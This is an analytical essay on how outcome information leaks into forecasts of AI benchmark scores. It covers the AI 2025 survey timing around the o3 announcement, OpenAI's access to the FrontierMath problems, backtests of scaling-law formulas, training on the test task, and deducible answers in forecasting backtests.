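The two groups may have differed in other ways, since people chose when to answer, but that seems unlikely to explain a jump from 10% to 50%. The news seems to have affected other forecasts too. Binksmith and colleagues charted the answers to each question before and after the o3 announcement, and they describe the later RE-Bench forecasts as generally more bullish, even though the best score on that benchmark had hardly changed.

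Combining the early and late groups can also make respondents look better at judging their own uncertainty. Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of 132 ranges contained it, which is close to 80%. But if two thirds of those ranges came from the late group, and 90% of the late ranges contained the result, then only about half of the early ranges did.

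The final ranking gives some idea of how much answering late helped. Of the 413 people ranked, 138 had answered before o3 and 275 after. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the positions of three staff members, both overall and within their own group. These positions imply that only 8 of the top 41 had answered early, compared with about 14 if timing had made no difference. Late respondents were about twice as likely to reach the top 41, but the advantage was far from decisive, since two early respondents finished in the top ten.

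### Were the forecasters about right?

The AI Futures Project concludes that the combined forecast was "about right on benchmarks". It adds that, taken naively, this would put the world roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median forecast.

Respondents who answered on the last day still had to predict more than 11 months ahead, and they were entitled to use o3's score because it was public. Their median was wrong by about 10 points, while assuming that the best score would stay at 24% would have been wrong by about 17. The early group also beat the assumption of no change, missing by 30 points instead of almost 39. Both groups therefore showed some foresight, but they were far less accurate than the combined median suggests. The leak arises only when someone presents that median as what forecasters expected at the end of November.

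Without FrontierMath, the verdict depends on four benchmarks. The RE-Bench forecast was excellent, although the result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high and the one for Cybench 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later raised the result to 72.6%, which increased the error from about 6 points to almost 13. The forecasters correctly expected large gains on all five benchmarks. It is fair to call that "about right", but too generous to say that they predicted the scores accurately.

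The accuracy of these forecasts is also weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected it by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Outdated and missing scores on the form

The form showed respondents the best score so far on each benchmark, and the organisers updated some of these scores several weeks after the launch. For a while, people who followed AI news knew about o3 while others had only the old numbers. Epoch AI found that some respondents started from 55% when explaining their SWE-bench Verified forecasts, although OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3. Some people may have answered after the announcement without knowing about it, so the split between early and late answers is imperfect.

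The 71.7% was misleading because, according to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts at each task, while the survey allowed only one. Under the survey's rules, the best score in December had risen from 55% to 62%. Anyone who started from 72% started about 10 points too high, which may help explain why the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubts that flawed tasks kept the score down, but OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified makes that possibility harder to rule out.

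On Cybench the organisers made the opposite mistake and left out information that people could legitimately have used. The form gave the best score as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's o1 had scored 45% in a test by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). The organisers did not know about this result while the survey was running. The institutes' account mentions the release of o1 on 5 December, so people who answered in the survey's first days probably could not have known about it either.

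The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points on Cybench. Adding that to 45% gives 72%, which would have cut the error from 20 points to 10. This estimate is rough, since people who saw a higher starting score might have expected slower progress. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts were also low because some respondents did not extend the existing trend and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability.

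The revenue question had a similar fault. The form gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI now puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that it has the newer figure in hindsight. Using it to explain the error is reasonable, but it would be unfair to mark respondents down for not knowing it.

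### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

The score that moved the forecasts came from a test OpenAI ran itself, on problems it had the answers to. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI and owned them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 announcement but explained the access terms only later, so people who revised their forecasts in December could not have taken those terms into account.

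Under the agreement, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a held-out set of 50 problems, which would let Epoch AI check whether the model did worse without the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it explained the arrangement, so the set could not have been used to check the December score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that it had not yet verified the 25% score, though he personally believed the score was genuine. His comment is quoted beneath *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

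Epoch AI also wrote there that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters replied that some risk would remain. A developer can test many versions of a model on the same problems and keep the best one, which raises the score without training on the problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI employees had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out". None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems, but outsiders had no way to check.

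The first independent test of the released model cast doubt on the 25% score. Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). However, the two tests differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 may also have been a different version of the model. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 later reached 18.7%, so the test setup evidently affects the score.

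This difference also affects how to grade the late forecasters. They started from OpenAI's 24%, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the best score rose 22 points after o3, from 18.7% to 40.7%. The late median implied a rise of about 26 points. Much of its 10-point error may therefore have come from the starting score rather than from misjudging how fast models would improve.

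### What 50 held-out problems can show

A held-out comparison avoids most differences in setup because the same model takes both parts of the test under the same conditions. If the model scores much higher on the problems its developer has seen, access may have helped. The two parts need to be equally hard, so the problems should ideally be split at random.

The difficulty is that 50 problems are very few. For a model with a 40% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score (the typical size of chance variation) is

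√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points

The model could easily score from 26% to 54% without any change in its ability. Chance also affects the score on the seen part, so the two scores would need to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reducing the standard error of the held-out score to 2.5 points would take 384 held-out problems, more than the 300 that OpenAI commissioned.

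Epoch AI has since published such comparisons for three OpenAI models. It now calls the original problems Tiers 1–3 and has added a harder Tier 4, with 48 problems that are not public. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
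|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row fits the pattern a leak would produce, but the 10-point gap is not statistically significant. Its standard error is about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage on the seen problems to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI also has the wording of all the Tiers 1–3 problems, including the held-out ones. If it had worked out the answers itself or studied the problem types, both scores could have risen together, and the gap would not show it.

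Tier 4 is a cleaner test in this respect because OpenAI has neither the wording nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems. All three models did better on those than on the other 28, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. That is reassuring, but the gap in favor of the held-out problems is suspiciously large. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solved problems had been scattered at random over the 48, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may be easier, which could mask the effect of a modest leak. The three results also share the same 20 problems, so they aren't independent checks.

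Models from other developers could help settle this, because only OpenAI has access. If a Google model, which should have seen neither part, also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty between the two parts. If the Google model scored 50 points higher on them, OpenAI's smaller gap would suggest that access had helped its models on the rest. With only 48 problems, this comparison would need several models on each side.

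Even when problems are kept from developers, a model can still find published work that helps solve them. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended reasoning. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up mathematics papers, so this was within the rules, but it made the problem easier than the author intended.

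The survey's 40.7% also came from a version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 in which about 43% of the problems had some error. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed another five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In November 2025, it had also begun letting models use ten times as much text per problem. The near-perfect match with the combined forecast therefore depended on the test's errors and settings as well as on who answered the survey and when.

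### Timing in the 2026 survey

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Their announcement gives this deadline but no rule for results that come out while the survey is open. It ranks people who answered the 2025 survey before o3 separately from those who answered after, and the organisers could sensibly publish medians by date in the same way. They could also keep a copy of each version of the form and invite everyone to revise their answers on the last day.

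Another option is to keep the question open and record how the forecast changes. The forecasting platform Metaculus did this for the same FrontierMath question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), which opened on 4 December 2024. At one point, the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%. A later estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, very close to the result. But OpenAI announced a score of 40.3% for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model before the question closed, and anyone who answered after that could have come within half a point of the result by copying that score.

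## Statistical forecasts of benchmark scores, tested on later models

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey could follow the news while deciding on their forecasts. Outcome information can also leak into a formula fitted to earlier models' scores, because the person who builds it chooses the data, the curve and the test, often already knowing the results it is meant to predict.

OpenAI guarded against this when it trained GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of the model's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which the company registered before training ended. OpenAI measured smaller models, none trained with more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power (compute, for short), and extended their results with a power law:

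average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

Here C is the training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely to give a measurable pass rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

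A prediction made before GPT-4's results could not have been influenced by them. But OpenAI published the two together, so readers have to trust the company about the timing. They also have to trust it about five of the six groups, because it plotted only one. Strict preregistration means publishing a prediction, and the rule for judging it, before the data exist.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such predictions can be extended, using Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size and amount of training. They predicted how well the model trained with the most compute would solve GSM8K's arithmetic problems, using only results from models trained with less. The predictions became reliable only once the fit included a model with about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI may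 have been able to predict across a factor of 1,000 in compute because it dropped the hardest problems and predicted groups of similar difficulty separately.

Both methods need a series of models trained alike, with known compute. For the leading models, usually only the developer has that.

### Predicting one test from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of ability taken from standard benchmarks. The method has three steps:

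1. They put the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, such as MMLU and HumanEval, into a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They reduced the columns to three principal components. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, and each further one captures as much as possible of what remains. The first accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together for about 97%.
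3. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, from the components to the score on the test they wanted to predict.

In most cases the fitted formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β₁·PC₁ + β₂·PC₂ + β₃·PC₃ + α

Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so x is too. For AgentBench, a collection of tasks for AI agents, the published version is

x = 2.34·MMLU + 0.82·ARC-C + 0.32·HellaSwag + 0.54·Winogrande + 0.60·TruthfulQA − 0.42·GSM8K + 2.63·HumanEval − 6.37

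The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 87.2% on HumanEval. These and its other published scores give an x of about −0.52, from which the formula (with a small adjustment for the lowest possible score) predicts about 38% on AgentBench. Ruan and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the fit and report that the prediction was accurate.

### A split by strength is not a split by date

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 models that had used more. They used only the 47 models to compute the components and fill in missing scores. If they had used all 77, the other 30 models' scores would have influenced the measure of ability, leaking part of the test data into the formulas before they were fitted.

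The predictions matched the results well, even on tasks such as unscrambling words, where most weaker models do little better than guessing and earlier researchers had described sudden jumps in ability. However, two of the settings depended on results. Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, which may slightly inflate the reported accuracy. On arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the models in the fit had near-perfect scores. This second choice is less of a concern because it made the test harder.

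The more important limitation is that some models used for fitting came out after models in the test group. Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, was used for fitting, while BLOOM, a large model from 2022, was used for testing. Nobody forecasting BLOOM's scores in 2022 could have used Gemma's. The formula therefore reflects training methods that developers worked out after some of the test models came out. Compute is also an imperfect guide to strength. Phi-2, which Ruan and colleagues used for fitting, scores 58% on MMLU, compared with 31% for BLOOM.

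This split tests whether a formula extends from small training runs to large ones, but not whether a formula from 2022 would still have worked in 2024.

### Formulas published before the models

Ruan and colleagues also ran a test in chronological order. In May 2024 they published their formulas with all the constants filled in, and promised to report after four months how well these predicted the performance of new models. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time.

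The formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on the tasks with apparent jumps in ability. The researchers called their predictions for GSM8K with plain prompts "a bit off", but these were still better than predictions from compute. The new models could not have influenced the formulas' constants, so this test is much stronger evidence than the split by compute. However, the registered table of formulas did not specify how large an error would count as a failure, so readers have to decide for themselves how serious the GSM8K errors are.

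The formulas need a new model's own scores as inputs, so they cannot forecast progress on their own, however accurate they are. In May 2024, for example, nobody could have entered Llama 3.1 405B's MMLU score. The method is useful to someone who already has a new model and wants to predict its score on an expensive test. To predict next year's AgentBench score, a forecaster would first have to forecast next year's scores on seven other benchmarks.

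Contamination of those benchmarks would distort the prediction. If memorised answers added ten points to GPT-4's HumanEval score, for example, its predicted AgentBench score would be about 6 points too high. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination.

### From a release date to a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast models that did not exist yet, so they started from two quantities that a forecaster can project into the future, a model's release date and its training compute. They predicted benchmark scores from each quantity directly, through the first principal component, and through a rating from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings, like those used in chess.

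The routes that use an intermediate measure combine two fits. A straight line predicts the rating (or component) of the leading models from the date or compute, and a sigmoid then predicts the benchmark score from that rating or component. For example, the line might predict the rating of the best model next January, and the sigmoid would convert that rating into a score.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window:

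1. Fit on the oldest group and predict the second.
2. Fit on the two oldest groups and predict the third.
3. Fit on the three oldest groups and predict the newest.

The split is by date, so the formula never uses the benchmark scores of later models. They also recomputed the component at each step, using only the models available by then and leaving out the benchmark they were predicting.

The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models. An error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

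| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method forecasts a model's principal component from its release date, then uses that component to predict its benchmark score. Its error was 0.082 on leading models. When Pimpale and colleagues used new models' actual components instead of forecasting them, the error was 0.068, but this figure covers all models. Comparing the two therefore gives only a rough idea of how much Ruan and colleagues gained by having the new models' scores.

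### What the dated backtest still let through

A Chatbot Arena rating keeps changing after a model's release, as more people vote and new competitors join. A forecaster in early 2024 would have used the ratings of that time, but Pimpale and colleagues used one later set of ratings for every step of the backtest. That set includes models from September 2024.

Ruan and colleagues happen to list ratings from 2 February 2024, which makes it possible to estimate the size of this leak.

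| Model | Rating on 2 February 2024 | Later rating in the backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1024 | 1037 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1042 | 1063 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1082 | 1093 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat | 1082 | 1077 |
| WizardLM 13B | 1058 | 1058 |

Of the eight models in both lists, Llama 2 13B had the largest change in rating, at 21 points. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, so the later votes mattered little for these models. They could matter more for a newly released model whose first rating was based on few votes.

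The data for the final forecasts assign the scores of some updated models to dates before anyone could have measured them. Pimpale and colleagues list the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo under March 2022, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo under November 2023. If the original versions were weaker, this misdating makes the early models look too good, which flattens the trend and makes the forecasts too low.

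The choice of route can also leak outcome information. Pimpale and colleagues compared six routes on the same backtest that supplies the errors, and the smallest of several noisy errors is usually below that route's true error. If all six routes had a true error of 0.100, and chance typically moved each measured error by 0.020 independently of the others, the smallest measured error would average about 0.075. The actual routes share data, which makes the effect smaller.

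Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on the route from release date through the rating because ratings were available for almost all leading models. Its error of 0.095 was the second lowest, after 0.082. Since they didn't choose the route for having the lowest error, 0.095 probably understates the true error less than the lowest figure would. The difference between the two errors may well be chance, given how few leading models there were. A cleaner design would choose the route using the earlier groups of models and report its error only on the newest group.

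Pimpale and colleagues report the results of all six routes and share their code, so readers can see what they tried. Many studies of this kind report less. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling trends in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 provided analysis code. They also showed that such details can change a paper's conclusions.

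### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026, which tested their method on results that did not yet exist. They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts are for a simple setup in which the model can run commands, run Python code and edit files, with a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecasts also use the best results from public leaderboards.

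The table sets the forecasts next to the end-of-2025 results from the AI 2025 survey.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

(For SWE-bench Verified, the paper's own list of contributions gives 55% and 85% instead.)

Only the high-elicitation forecasts can be compared with the best results. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. Their typical error was 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 points in the backtest, but two results are too few to tell whether the backtest was too optimistic. There was good reason to expect a larger error, since the backtest covered ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, with some windows only two months long, whereas the live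 forecasts were for agents almost a year ahead.

The survey's median respondent had forecast 88% and 62% on the same two benchmarks, so the formula and the survey respondents made almost the same errors. Both may have relied on the same misleading scores. Memorised or retrieved fixes may also have affected both the SWE-bench Verified scores used to make the forecast and the later ones used to test it.

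RE-Bench is harder to judge. The forecast of 0.73 extends a series of runs by METR, which had not put much effort into elicitation. The best score in that series was 0.51, but the survey form already listed a best score of 0.61, so about 0.10 of the final gap of 0.40 was there at the start. Faster progress could explain much of the rest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored new reasoning models, such as o1, which use extra computing power while they work on an answer.

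They also forecast that a model would reach the expert score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best model had passed 1 by the end of 2025. That is inside the interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

The low-elicitation forecasts of 54% and 55% have not been scored. To score them, someone would have to run the leading models of January 2026 in the same simple setup. The setup matters a great deal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple one and 62.2% in the best public one. Judged against the 80.9% result, the forecast of 54% would look like a failure, while the forecast of 87% would look fairly good. Pimpale and colleagues published their setup, so a fair test is possible as long as the models stay available.

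### Rolling tests of what a model can reach

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a model can score given the compute used for its pretraining. Developers and hobbyists adapt the same base model in many ways, with very different results, so the paper fits a curve that 98% of the models at each level of compute should fall below.

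They sorted thousands of open models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve on each period and tested it on the next. This rolling test drops the older data at each step, while an expanding window would keep them.

The measure of success is coverage, the share of new models that score below the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is fairly loose, because at 96% coverage, 4% of the new models beat the curve, twice as many as intended. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended coverage by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 points for the sigmoid.

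Zhang, Jin and colleagues also scored the curve only over the range of compute that both periods shared, so the test never extends it to larger amounts. Ruan and colleagues' split is almost the reverse, since it extends to more compute but doesn't separate the models by date. The new models in Zhang, Jin and colleagues' test also include further variants of old base models, which makes the next period easier to predict.

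Mathematics was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, more newer models than expected scored above the curve fitted to older models, especially in the earliest test. IFEval, which tests instruction following, showed a weaker drift of the same kind. In a separate analysis based on model size and date, scores near the top of the range for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

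A forecast that ignores the date can be badly wrong. Zhang, Jin and colleagues' single curve for MATH Level 5 gives a reachable score of 54% at 10²⁴ training operations, roughly the amount needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The later estimate for a model of that size is 94%. The two estimates come from different fits, but that alone can't explain a 40-point gap.

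Zhang, Jin and colleagues then tested about 2,400 models missing from the original data, some released as late as March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores in most cases, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

One possible cause of the drift is that newer models have memorised mathematics problems. Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for this in AIME 2025, a competition held that February. They used 90 leading models' scores on the older MATH-500 to predict their AIME scores. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the method can't detect memorisation that raised scores on both tests.

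### Practice on the type of question

Models can also improve on a benchmark by practising its type of question without seeing the actual questions. For instance, a developer might add multiple-choice quizzes to the training data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first released in 2024. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between old and new models misleading.

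Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

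A second experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues helps to separate practice from memorised answers. ARC and HellaSwag are two older tests, usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D. Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when the researchers removed the options. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests.

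After the extra training, the apparent progress since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. A forecaster who extended the original trend would have been projecting how quickly developers adapt to known tests. That can still give a good forecast of scores on the same benchmark, but a poor forecast of ability or of scores on a new benchmark that nobody has practised for.

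The experiment shows that older models could catch up with a small amount of suitable training. It does not prove that the newer models' gains came from familiarity alone, because training on 600,000 worked mathematics examples teaches some mathematics and could also erase a real difference in skill.

The results from 2026 partly fit this account. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models already scored near the top of the range on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, the two benchmarks where the curves drifted. Much of the gain on those two must therefore come from the later adaptation of the models. The stable curves on the other four benchmarks don't contradict the earlier findings, since practice with multiple-choice questions may already have been common by mid-2024.

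But Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not give all their models the same practice, so they can't separate familiarity with the question format from ability. Such familiarity helps little on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, so the rise in scores there from 2% to 40.7% during roughly the same years suggests that a good part of the progress in mathematics was real.

### What each design can rule out

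The designs differ in which later information they exclude.

| Design | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's registered prediction | Fitting the curve to GPT-4's results | Selective reporting, since publication came afterwards |
| Ruan and colleagues' split by compute | Fitting to the stronger models' scores on the target test | Use of models released after those in the test |
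| Ruan and colleagues' published formulas | Adjusting the formulas to the 20 new models | Large errors in forecasting the inputs |
| Pimpale and colleagues' expanding window | Fitting to later benchmark scores | Later votes in the ratings, and a lucky choice among six routes |
| Pimpale and colleagues' dated forecasts | Any use of results from after February 2025 | Disagreement about which setup counts |
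| Zhang, Jin and colleagues' rolling periods | Fitting to the next period's scores | Failure at larger amounts of compute |

The dated forecasts exclude the most leakage, because the results did not exist when Pimpale and colleagues chose the method, data and curve. But a year of waiting produced only two results that can be graded fairly, while the backtest covered six benchmarks at once. A sensible compromise is to use backtests to discard bad methods and to treat backtest error as a lower limit on the error to expect from a live forecast.

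None of these designs deals with practice on the test task or with contaminated benchmarks, both of which can inflate even a correctly dated score. To guard against practice, a forecaster could register a second prediction for a benchmark that is still private, or for scores after every model has received the same extra training. If the prediction for the public test held and the second one failed, familiarity with the test probably explains much of the trend.

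Forecasters can also specify more in advance than Ruan and colleagues or Pimpale and colleagues did. When they register a forecast, they should state the setup and how large an error would count as a failure. They should also save the ratings with the forecast, since the website will have changed them by the time anyone checks.

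## Forecasting questions about the past whose answers can be deduced

A year of waiting produced only two fair tests of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts. Researchers who test AI forecasters face similar delays, so many use backtests, which ask about past events and also let every model answer the same questions. But the people who choose the questions already know the outcomes, and their choices can reveal the answers.

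### Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday

Paleka and colleagues (ICLR 2026) imagine a researcher running a backtest in 2025 with a question that was reasonable to ask in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The answer is no, because she died in 2022, but a forecaster who had never heard of her death could still deduce it. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" in 2025, and the question could be in the test only if the answer was no.

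Logical leakage occurs when the answer to a question can be deduced from the fact that someone is asking and scoring it at a given time. The forecaster only has to know or guess when the researcher will score the answers. A backtest can also leak through a search engine that returns later pages or a model that remembers the outcome, but logical leakage can occur without either.

Forecasters who ignore the clue that a question was settled early can get unfairly bad scores. Suppose a website has 100 questions from 2023 about whether various events will happen before 2036, and each event has a 40% chance. By January 2024, five of the events have happened and the other 95 questions are still open. A researcher who collects only settled questions gets those five, all with the answer yes, so a forecaster who correctly gave each event a 40% chance scores badly.

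| Forecaster | Brier score on the five settled questions | Brier score on all 100 questions in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Always says 100% | 0 | 0.60 |

The backtest puts the worse forecaster first.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published test sets. One set, collected by Halawi and colleagues in 2024, contains questions that were settled between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have been settled that early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the set were settled early in this way and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had been settled by August 2024.

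These shares are small, but the differences between good forecasters' scores are also small. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.20 answered all of these questions perfectly by deduction, its score would improve by about 0.008 on the first set and 0.020 on the second. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), a gap that is also 0.020. Those scores come from a different test, so the comparison shows only that a leak of this size could matter.

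### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets offer a limited supply of settled questions, so some researchers use a language model to write new ones from news articles. For example, Dai and colleagues built the Daily Oracle benchmark from articles that report the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways this process can reveal the answers or distort the test.

- News favours things that happen. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A forecaster who knows where the questions came from should therefore lean towards yes.
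- The questions contain too much detail. One of them asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand. A sensible forecaster might say 1% and get a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible.
- Failed companies disappear from the news. If a company shuts down in early 2025, its revenue in the third quarter will be zero. Someone could reasonably have asked about that revenue in 2024, but a researcher working from later articles is unlikely to do so. The test then makes it look safer than it was to assume that a company will survive.

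To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

The main text of Paleka and colleagues' paper reports that a classifier was more than 80% accurate on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions. The appendix instead gives up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Both figures are far too high for a small model with no access to the news. When Paleka and colleagues recreated the question-writing process with newer models and better instructions, the classifier still got 55% of the four-option questions right.

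Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, since even a small model can learn which kinds of events are common. The classifier scored 55% on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 59% on questions from another, Manifold. If those were yes-or-no questions, as seems likely, such general knowledge adds only roughly 5 to 9 points to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the classifier's success on Daily Oracle therefore probably came from clues in the wording.

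Paleka and colleagues also estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific, but they call this judgement inherently subjective. The 3.8% figure is firmer, because anyone can compare a question's deadline with the date of scoring. These faults could have let a model score well without forecasting, but Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the faults inflated the published results of AI forecasters.

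### A rule for choosing questions

Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the time of scoring. The table applies this rule to the question about the Queen and to one from FABench, a set of backtest questions described in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026).

| Question | Date of scoring | Could a "yes" be checked? | Could a "no" be checked? | Use it? |
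|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? | 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| The same question | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 exceed 0.6%? | After the official release on 13 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

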